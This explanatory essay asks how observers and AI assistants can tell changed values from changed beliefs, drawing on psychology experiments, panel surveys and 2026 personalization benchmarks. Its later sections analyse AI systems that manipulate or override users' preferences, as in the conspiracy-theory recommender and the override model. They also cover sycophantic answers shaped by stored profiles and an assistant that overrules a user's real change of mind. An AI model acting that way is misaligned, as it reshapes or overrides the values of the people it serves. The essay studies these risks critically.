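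Strong opinions did little to stop people from accepting answers they hadn't given. A few weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election, researchers asked people in the street how they intended to vote and what they thought about 12 campaign issues. The experimenter secretly swapped their answer sheet for one that favored the other side, and asked them to justify some of the answers. Participants noticed only 20% of the altered answers, and when they did, they usually assumed they had misread the question. When the experimenter added up the answers, 91% of participants had a total that favored the coalition they had opposed. The experimenter then asked again how they would vote, and 10% had switched sides and another 22% had become undecided. The other two thirds did neither, which means many people accepted the false answers without changing how they intended to vote.

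The swaps also affected later choices. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they made their original choice 93% of the time if the experimenter hadn't swapped the faces, and 56% of the time if he had. The 93% suggests that the original preferences weren't just random, although some people may have remembered their first choice and repeated it. The 56% is close to an even split, so on average the swaps nearly erased the original preference. Ratings of the faces shifted more than choices did. People tended to rate the face they had wrongly been told they chose above the one they had really chosen.

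The card trick directly changed only the person's belief about which face she had picked. She may have concluded from this that she liked that face, and so been mistaken about her own values, or she may have come to like it. Her second choice would be the same either way. If we think of people as discovering their values, she "discovered" something that the experimenter had made up.

Self-reports can still be useful despite these results. The commuter has months of rides to think back on, whereas the participants had a few seconds with a stranger's face. But if she says she stopped cycling because she fears a crash, her confidence and the detail in her account are poor evidence that this was the reason. Asking her may also affect what she does next, if she then tries to act consistently with her answer.

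### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists had long believed that ordinary choices, made without any trick, also change preferences. In the *free-choice* experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank them all again. The chosen object tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, and psychologists call the total movement *spread*. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has given up one good print for another feels better if she decides that the one she gave up wasn't so good.

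Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A person's first ranking is an imperfect measure of what they like. Their choice is a second measure, and we can use it to infer in which direction the first was probably wrong.

Suppose 100 people all rank print A two places above print B, but 75 of them actually prefer A by four places and 25 prefer B by four places. Each person chooses the print she actually prefers, and for simplicity we assume the second ranking is accurate.

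| Choice | People | A's lead in the first ranking | A's lead in the second ranking | Movement towards the chosen print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 25 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

A's average lead across the group is 2 places both times. But the experimenter measures movement towards the print each person chose, which averages (75 × 2 + 25 × 6) / 100 = 3 places, so he would conclude that choosing had changed what people liked.

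A control group that makes no choice doesn't solve the problem, because the experimenter doesn't know which of its members would have chosen B. In many studies, researchers left out the people who chose the print they had ranked lower and compared the rest with everyone in the control group. In this example, the remaining 75 people would show a movement of 2 towards A, and the control group would show none. Chen and Risen prove that some spread should appear whenever rankings and choices both partly reflect stable preferences and the rankings aren't perfectly accurate.

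The same mistake can occur without any rankings. Egan, Santos and Bloom had four-year-olds choose between two of three equally rated stickers, then choose between the rejected sticker and the third. The children picked the rejected one only 37% of the time. Rejecting a sticker could have made them like it less, but fixed preferences could also produce this result. If a child prefers A to B, her full order of preference must be ABC, ACB or CAB. B comes before C in only one of these, so if all three are equally likely, she should pick B over C about a third of the time.

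To separate the two effects, Chen and Risen asked people to choose between the art prints they had ranked 7th and 9th. Some chose before ranking the prints a second time, and others chose after. In the first experiment, with 80 students, the spread was 2.20 places for those who chose before and 1.75 for those who chose after. The choice can't have caused the 1.75-place spread, because those students hadn't chosen yet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before and 0.94 for those who chose after (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had a real effect.

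Other experiments avoid the problem by making the choice uninformative. Johansson and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Tali Sharot and others, in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read. The screen had shown only meaningless strings of letters. Afterwards, people rated the destination they had supposedly chosen more highly than before, but they didn't lower their rating of the other one. Since their "choice" couldn't have reflected an existing preference, this is better evidence that believing they chose something can make people like it more. The face experiment also avoids the problem, because the experimenter decided which choices to reverse.

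Chen and Risen's point also applies to the commuter and her neighbors. Suppose a group of people all rated their enjoyment of cycling at 7 out of 10 in spring. Those who sell their bikes in autumn will probably give lower ratings that winter than those who keep them, even if nobody's enjoyment has changed. This is because selling a bike is a sign that the spring rating was too high.

### Which people changed their minds?

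More measurements should help, since errors tend to average out. In a *panel survey*, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times over several years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used such data in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* to compare two views of how attitudes develop. On one view, people actively update their beliefs and behavior when they learn new things. On the other, people settle into dispositions early in life, and their later answers fluctuate around those dispositions.

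The order of someone's answers can help distinguish these views. Suppose one person says no to a question and then yes two years later, while another says yes and then no. If both have settled dispositions and answer with some randomness, they are equally likely to say yes if asked a third time. If people update their opinions, the one who said yes most recently is more likely to say yes.

Kiley and Vaisey applied a model that combines both views to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels from 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed but fit settled dispositions somewhat better. Most observed changes appeared to be short-lived or measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more likely among younger people, and more common for public behavior and high-profile issues than for private attitudes.

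So an observer shouldn't rush to explain a single changed answer. But even a lasting change could be a change of either belief or values. Someone who comes to support legal marijuana may have decided that it does less harm than she thought, or she may care more about people's freedom to use it.

It is also hard to tell who changed. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, write the average change in a population as

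average change = rate × strength × direction

The rate is the share of people who changed, and the strength is how far those people moved on average. The direction is the share of changers who moved up minus the share who moved down. An average rise of 0.2 could mean that everyone moved up by 0.2, that one person in ten moved up by 2, or that everyone moved by 1, with 60% going up and 40% going down.

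Each person's answers are too inaccurate to settle this on their own, so Keskintürk and colleagues simulated a million data sets, varying how many people changed, how much, in which direction, and how accurately they answered. They compared these with real answers about legalizing marijuana from three survey waves and kept the 911 simulations that matched best. In most of these, the people who changed had mainly become more favorable to legalization. But the simulations ranged from many people changing a little to a few people changing a lot, and fitted the data almost equally well. Overall support for legal abortion was stable over the same years, and the data fitted both no change and changes in opposite directions that canceled out.

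They then simulated surveys in which they knew who had changed, and tried to identify those people from their answers. They identified 43% of the changers in the marijuana case and 36% in the abortion case. In a third case, modeled on a survey that asked 213 people about immigration spending 17 times, they identified 61%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the true rate and direction of change, which no one running a real survey would know. Asking more often and asking more reliable questions both helped.

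### Two programs that make the same call

If neither choices nor answers are enough, an observer could look at how a person reaches her decisions. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* illustrates this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money.

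Alice may want to win the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big hand. In this situation, one reward function is the exact negative of the other. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that Alice could be following.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| What she looks at | Her cards and those on the table | Bob's behavior |
| What she concludes | She will probably win | She will probably lose |
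| Her rule | Call if the chance of winning is above 50% | Call if the chance of winning is below 50% |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

Her values and beliefs both differ between the two columns, but the differences cancel out, so she makes the same call. An observer can tell which program she is following by reading it, but not from the call alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. The programmer has labeled one of them as the chance of winning, but a brain has no such labels. Suppose we found that Alice's brain computes a number x, which is higher for stronger cards, and that she calls whenever x is above 0.5. If x is her estimate of the chance of winning, she wants the money. If x is her estimate of the chance of *losing*, she thinks that strong cards lose, and she wants to lose. The computation is the same in both cases,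 so we could study it in complete detail and still not know what she wants.

We could compare x with how often Alice wins over many hands. If she wins about 80% of the hands in which x is 0.8, it is natural to read x as her estimate of her chance of winning, since the other reading makes her wrong about poker nearly all the time. I think that is a good reason, but it assumes that her beliefs are roughly accurate, as econometricians do when they assume rational expectations. If we want to find out whether someone has acquired a false belief, we can't identify her beliefs by looking for the numbers that match the facts.

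Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that if Alice is human, we could watch her in other situations, such as one where she knew Bob's cards. If she knew he had four tens and still called, she probably wouldn't be trying to win the money. But this again relies on assumptions about how people choose, for example that she didn't call by mistake.

### Could a brain signal separate value from belief?

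Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine signal prediction errors, which makes dopamine a candidate for one of these unlabeled variables. In the slot-machine model, if a payout is worth ρ to a player and she thinks the machine pays with probability m, her prediction error is ρ(1 − m) after a win and −ρm after a loss.

An observer can't separate her values from her beliefs using the error from a single win. That error is 1 if ρ is 2 and m is 0.5, and it is also 1 if ρ is 4/3 and m is 0.25. After a loss, the error is −1 in the first case and −1/3 in the second. If the observer could measure both the win and loss signals, he could add their sizes to get ρ. Dividing the size of the loss signal by ρ would then give him her belief, m, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

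He still couldn't work out ρ, because he doesn't know how strong a signal one unit of value produces. If both signals were half as large in autumn as in spring, the player might care half as much about money, or her dopamine cells might respond half as strongly to the same value. He would calculate the same belief in both seasons, because the unknown scale cancels when he divides one signal by the other. So in principle, such signals could show that her beliefs had stayed the same, but not whether she cared less about money.

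Real signals are harder to interpret. Dopamine cells fire slowly even at rest, so their firing rate can't drop very far after a loss, and an observer who didn't correct for this would underestimate m. It is also uncertain how closely dopamine follows reward in less controlled settings. Ke and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between dopamine levels in freely moving mice and the rewards they had inferred. They may have inferred the wrong rewards, or dopamine may have been signaling something other than reward, such as surprise. To decide between these explanations, they would need to know what the mice wanted.

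## What should an AI system do when it cannot tell?

An assistant on the commuter's phone has been suggesting cycle routes since spring, but by autumn she mostly takes the bus. The assistant has to decide what to do about the routes, and what would help her depends on why she switched.

| Why she cycles less | Probability, as the assistant judges it | Response that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Values: she dreads a crash more | 0.5 | Stop suggesting routes |
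| Beliefs: she thinks a crash likelier | 0.3 | Show her the accident figures |
| Skill: each ride now hurts | 0.2 | Suggest an electric bike |

Suppose the right response is worth 10 to her and a wrong one is worth −2. If the assistant acts at once on the most likely explanation, the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. The expected gain would be 1.6 from showing the accident figures and 0.4 from suggesting an electric bike.

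The assistant could also ask her first. If the question costs her 1 in time and annoyance, and her answer gives the real reason with probability q, then asking and following her answer is worth

10q − 2(1 − q) − 1 = 12q − 3

This is more than 4 only if q is above 7/12, or about 58%. She may well be that reliable about her own commute, but the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can give detailed reasons for choices they never made. A leading question such as "Are you worried about accidents?" could also suggest a reason to her.

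Trying the responses in turn may work better still, if the order is right. If the assistant first stops mentioning routes, she takes the bus whichever explanation is true, and the assistant learns nothing. It could instead show her the accident figures first, then suggest an electric bike if she still isn't riding, and stop mentioning routes only if that fails too. She then gains 10 if her beliefs had changed, 8 if her knee hurts and 6 if she dreads a crash more, for an average of 7.6. Asking her does better only if her answer is right more than 88% of the time. The calculation assumes that delay does no harm, that the assistant can see whether each response worked, and that a wrong response leaves her as she was. But the accident figures might frighten her, causing the change the assistant was trying to diagnose.

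### Can today's assistants tell what kind of change it is?

Many assistants now store what users tell them and use it months later. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists as an open question how they can distinguish a passing preference, such as an interest in a new hobby, from a lasting one. Several tests from 2026 measure how well assistants do this.

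To learn what people want an assistant to do, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, had annotators read 500 dialogues and choose between replies that took different approaches. When the user's preference was settled, 90% of choices went to a reply that acted on it. When the evidence was unclear, 82% went to replies that asked for information, checked the old preference or offered options. Even when new evidence had overturned the old preference, 68% still went to these replies, and only 26% went to a reply that switched to the new preference.

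Language models recognize such replies more reliably than they write them. Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When choosing among four replies, the models picked an acceptable approach 82% of the time when the evidence was unclear and 84% when the preference had changed. When writing their own replies, they took an acceptable approach only 37% and 48% of the time, mostly because they kept acting on the old preference. When told which approach to take, they carried it out on 95% of turns, so their difficulty was in choosing the approach.

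A temporary constraint causes similar trouble. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The user makes the same request and has the same lasting preference in both situations, but the answer should follow that preference in only one. In one pair, a user who insists on single-origin pour-over coffee wants advice on what to buy at a market. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Given a list of replies, Claude Opus 5 chose the pour-over in the first situation and the urn coffee in the second. But when it wrote its own answer to the second, it told her to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

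Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote suitable answers to both situations in only 4% to 18% of pairs. Lu and colleagues left out answers that hedged between two options, though a real user might have found some of them helpful. A stricter instruction about when to use stored preferences raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 18% to 27%.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer a new preference from an event in the user's life. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job without saying that her preference has changed, and months of conversation later the model has to choose the reply that suits her now. The best of 25 models chose correctly on 52.8% of questions. To make the test hard, Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong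 without seeing the history.

Overall accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the errors had little to do with change. A smaller experiment with newer models is more informative. Li and colleagues gave the models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models often failed to infer changes that they could use once the user stated them.

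A high score on this test wouldn't show that a model can identify what changed. The same reply counts as correct whether the chief executive has less time, has come to believe that open-ended discussion leads to worse decisions, or no longer enjoys it. But if she is only short of time, she may want Socratic discussion again on holiday.

To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described a planned experience and rated six preferences it might affect, before it and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, at least two of the ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale (not counting cases where all six moved). Some of this movement may be noise in the ratings. An assistant that revised its picture of a user after every event would therefore usually be wrong. In *EvoArena* (2026), by contrast,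 about 85% of a simulated user's eligible preferences follow a planned sequence of one to five changes. A system tuned to histories like these might learn to infer change too readily.

Behavior on social media is harder to interpret than conversation. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from more than a million real interactions, nearly 64% of which were skipped posts. A skip may mean dislike, or only that the person was busy. They therefore treated a single contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. Eight combinations of model and memory scored between 57% and 80% at tracking changes in preference, and between 45% and 60% on short-lived interests, such as those tied to a trip.

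In another test, models had to infer the hidden motives behind a user's preferences, and they scored between 42% and 66%. But the "correct" motives were also inferred from the user's recorded behavior, with the help of a language model. A high score would show that two models interpret behavior similarly, and such agreement, like agreement between human observers, is weak evidence that either is right.

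*HabitusMem* (2026) comes closer to testing causes. It includes pairs of histories that differ in one detail, such as whether a user bought jasmine tea for herself or as a gift, and checks whether the assistant's memory keeps that detail and whether it changes the assistant's later answer. A similar pair could test the commuter's case. She would mention a sore knee in one history and an alarming article in the other, and a good assistant would suggest an electric bike only in the first.

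### When the system causes the change

An assistant can also cause the change it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their mildest example is a program that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they like the products. More extreme versions involve propaganda, drugs or brain surgery.

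In this model, an AI system chooses once, at the start, whether to leave a woman alone or override her. If it leaves her alone, she does what best serves her original values. If it overrides her, she then does what best serves other values that the system has picked. An observer who knows how she would behave in both cases can interpret her in three ways.

| Interpretation | Her values if overridden | Why she behaves as she does if overridden |
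|---|---|---|
| Her values really change | The new ones | She pursues them rationally |
| A coincidence | The new ones | The system forces her, and what it forces her to do happens to serve them |
| Her values are overridden | The original ones | The system forces her to act against them |

All three predict exactly the same behavior. The model's only other combination, a woman who keeps her original values and always pursues them rationally, doesn't fit, because she would behave the same way in both cases.

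Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's values when it puts her in a situation where her behavior leads to high regret by those values. The system has done this on the third interpretation but not on the first, where her new behavior serves her new values perfectly. An observer therefore can't use this definition to detect manipulation without deciding what she really wants.

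A system that is merely unsure may have a reason to override her. Let ε be the probability it gives to the new values being real. If it overrides her, it expects

ε × (how well her new behavior serves the new values) + (1 − ε) × (how well it serves the original values)

Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10 by her original values. Her behavior after the override would be worth 9.8 by those values and 20 by the new ones. If ε is 5%, overriding is worth 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 9.8 = 10.31, so the system overrides her even though, by its own estimate, there is a 95% chance that this will make her slightly worse off. The same happens at any ε above about 2%. The system also picks the new values, so it can search for ones that are very easy to satisfy and barely interfere with the old ones.

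The result depends on comparing 20 units of one set of values with 10 units of another, and her behavior doesn't determine that exchange rate. A designer could rescale every set of values so that the best achievable result is always worth 10. Overriding her would then be worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 9.8 = 9.81, so the system would leave her alone. Rescaling is a sensible precaution, but it adds another normative assumption. It also works only because the woman in this example already chooses perfectly. If her own mistakes would leave her with 9 out of 10, the system could gain by changing her so that she pursued her original values perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this implication and call it the darker side of an earlier argument that robots shouldn't blindly obey irrational people. They add that their model doesn't yet represent "mental integrity" or self-determination, the things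 most people would object to losing.

### Which values should the system serve?

Someone who knew exactly how a person's values would change would still have to decide which of those values to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by assuming all the facts are known. Its model adds one variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state to the usual description of sequential choice. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the worth of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The system's actions can change both the state of the world and θ.

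In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first values being shown one at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values each further one at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), showing him theories scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the next nine, a total of 800, so the system converts him. More generally, they prove for a simple class of cases that if a changed person can be given a higher average reward than an unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person.

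They compare eight aims that a designer might choose.

| Which values judge each moment? | How the aim can fail |
|---|---|
| His values at that moment | It pays to make him easier to please |
| His values at the end | Almost any influence is acceptable if he finally approves |
| His values at the start | He can't change his mind, or gets what he once wanted and hates it |
| The values he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on those values, and may still push him away from them |
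| His values at that moment, allowing only changes that would have happened anyway | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| His values at that moment, with no planning ahead | Influence that pays off at once remains attractive |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set he could come to have, acting only if none of them prefers inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

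A system that judges by a person's initial values can stop him from changing, although this aim looks the safest because the system gains nothing by giving him values it will ignore. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and even pull him back if he begins to lose interest. This aim can also lead the system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. The system serves his present ambition by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though each day scores −10 by his new values.

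A recommender that plans only one step ahead can also cause problems. It may favor clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust in the service only later. Planning further ahead takes that loss of trust into account, but it also makes slow campaigns like Bob's conversion worthwhile.

The reward functions alone don't show which influence is acceptable. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons, the same numbers would describe a boy who hates practicing at first and is later glad that someone made him do it. Most people would judge the two cases differently.

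Part of the difference may be how the change comes about, but the model doesn't separate changes in belief from changes in preference, because Carroll and colleagues define θ to include both, along with emotions. If the commuter wrongly thinks that one ride in two ends in a crash, her reward function ranks the bus above the bike, and a system that serves her initial reward function will preserve her mistake. A designer who could separate beliefs from values might instead let the system correct her belief and leave her values alone. That would be a better aim than most of the eight, but behavior doesn't show which is which. Accurate information can also change what people want, especially if the system chooses which facts to show.

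Some existing systems resemble the worse entries in the table. Training a recommender to maximize clicks over time means judging each click by the user's values at that moment. Developers train language models on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles judging by values at the end and can reward flattery. In 2022, Carroll and others had already proposed estimating how a recommender would shift its users' preferences and penalizing those shifts, measured roughly against how the preferences would have developed without it.

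Stored profiles give an AI system another way to influence users. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined sycophantic answers, which lean towards what the user already thinks. When the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses reversed too. The experiment measured the models' answers, not whether users' opinions changed. But if the commuter's profile records that she considers cycling dangerous, an assistant might slant its answers about accidents to match. Her false belief would then last longer, and her continued bus trips would seem to confirm the profile.

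### What each precaution costs

Keeping several explanations open protects the commuter from a confident mistake but makes the help she gets vaguer. It doesn't protect her from a system that can choose which explanation comes true, since a 5% chance that the new values were real was enough to make overriding worthwhile. A designer could forbid the system from counting any values that its own actions would produce. The system would then have no reason to convert Bob, but it would also ignore the boy's later love of the piano.

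Asking is the simplest remedy for a change the system didn't cause, and the gain from one plain sentence in *HorizonBench* suggests that the answer can be useful. The assistant could then store the answer. *TransMem* (2026) describes a memory that records each update as a transition from an old preference to a new one, and recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what it holds. If the commuter's entry included "sore knee" as the reason for "prefers the bus", the assistant would know to ask about cycling again once the knee had healed. But such records are sensitive and go out of date. They can also encourage overconfidence. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), storing memories in files helped assistants select the right preference, but the assistants then applied preferences where they didn't belong.

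When an AI system may have caused the change, when it asks the person what they want matters more than how it words the question. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob would refuse conspiracy theories if asked before the change and request more if asked after it. They point out that relearning his values at regular intervals may not help, because he would confirm the new ones.

The same problem arises even when a change is reversible. In the model, Bob returns to his old self as soon as the system stops influencing him, but once the influence has begun, he doesn't want it to stop. A user could agree in advance to a date on which the assistant drops its personalization for a while, to show what she chooses without it. She would get worse suggestions for some weeks, and the test would miss any change that lasts after the influence stops.

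Strict limits on influence also rule out much of what people want from these systems, because a tutor or therapy program is supposed to change its users. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. Limits also require a baseline of "doing nothing", which is hard to define for an assistant that someone consults every day. If the assistant stays silent about accident figures, the commuter may keep a false belief that one sentence would have corrected.

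A cautious system can also mistake a real change of mind for an error. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, as she feared, but she may also have had good news from her doctor or decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live longer. Refusing would help her in the first case but overrule her in the other two.

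The assistant could offer to cancel the rule from next week instead of tonight. Temptation is usually strongest when the food is close, so if Alice still asks several days ahead, her request is more likely to reflect what she has learned or decided. She would miss one dinner and feel some irritation at being second-guessed. The delay would not help if the assistant had spent the past months soothing her worries about her health because she gave it better ratings when it did. She would then ask to cancel the rule from next week just as calmly as she would ask to cancel it tonight.
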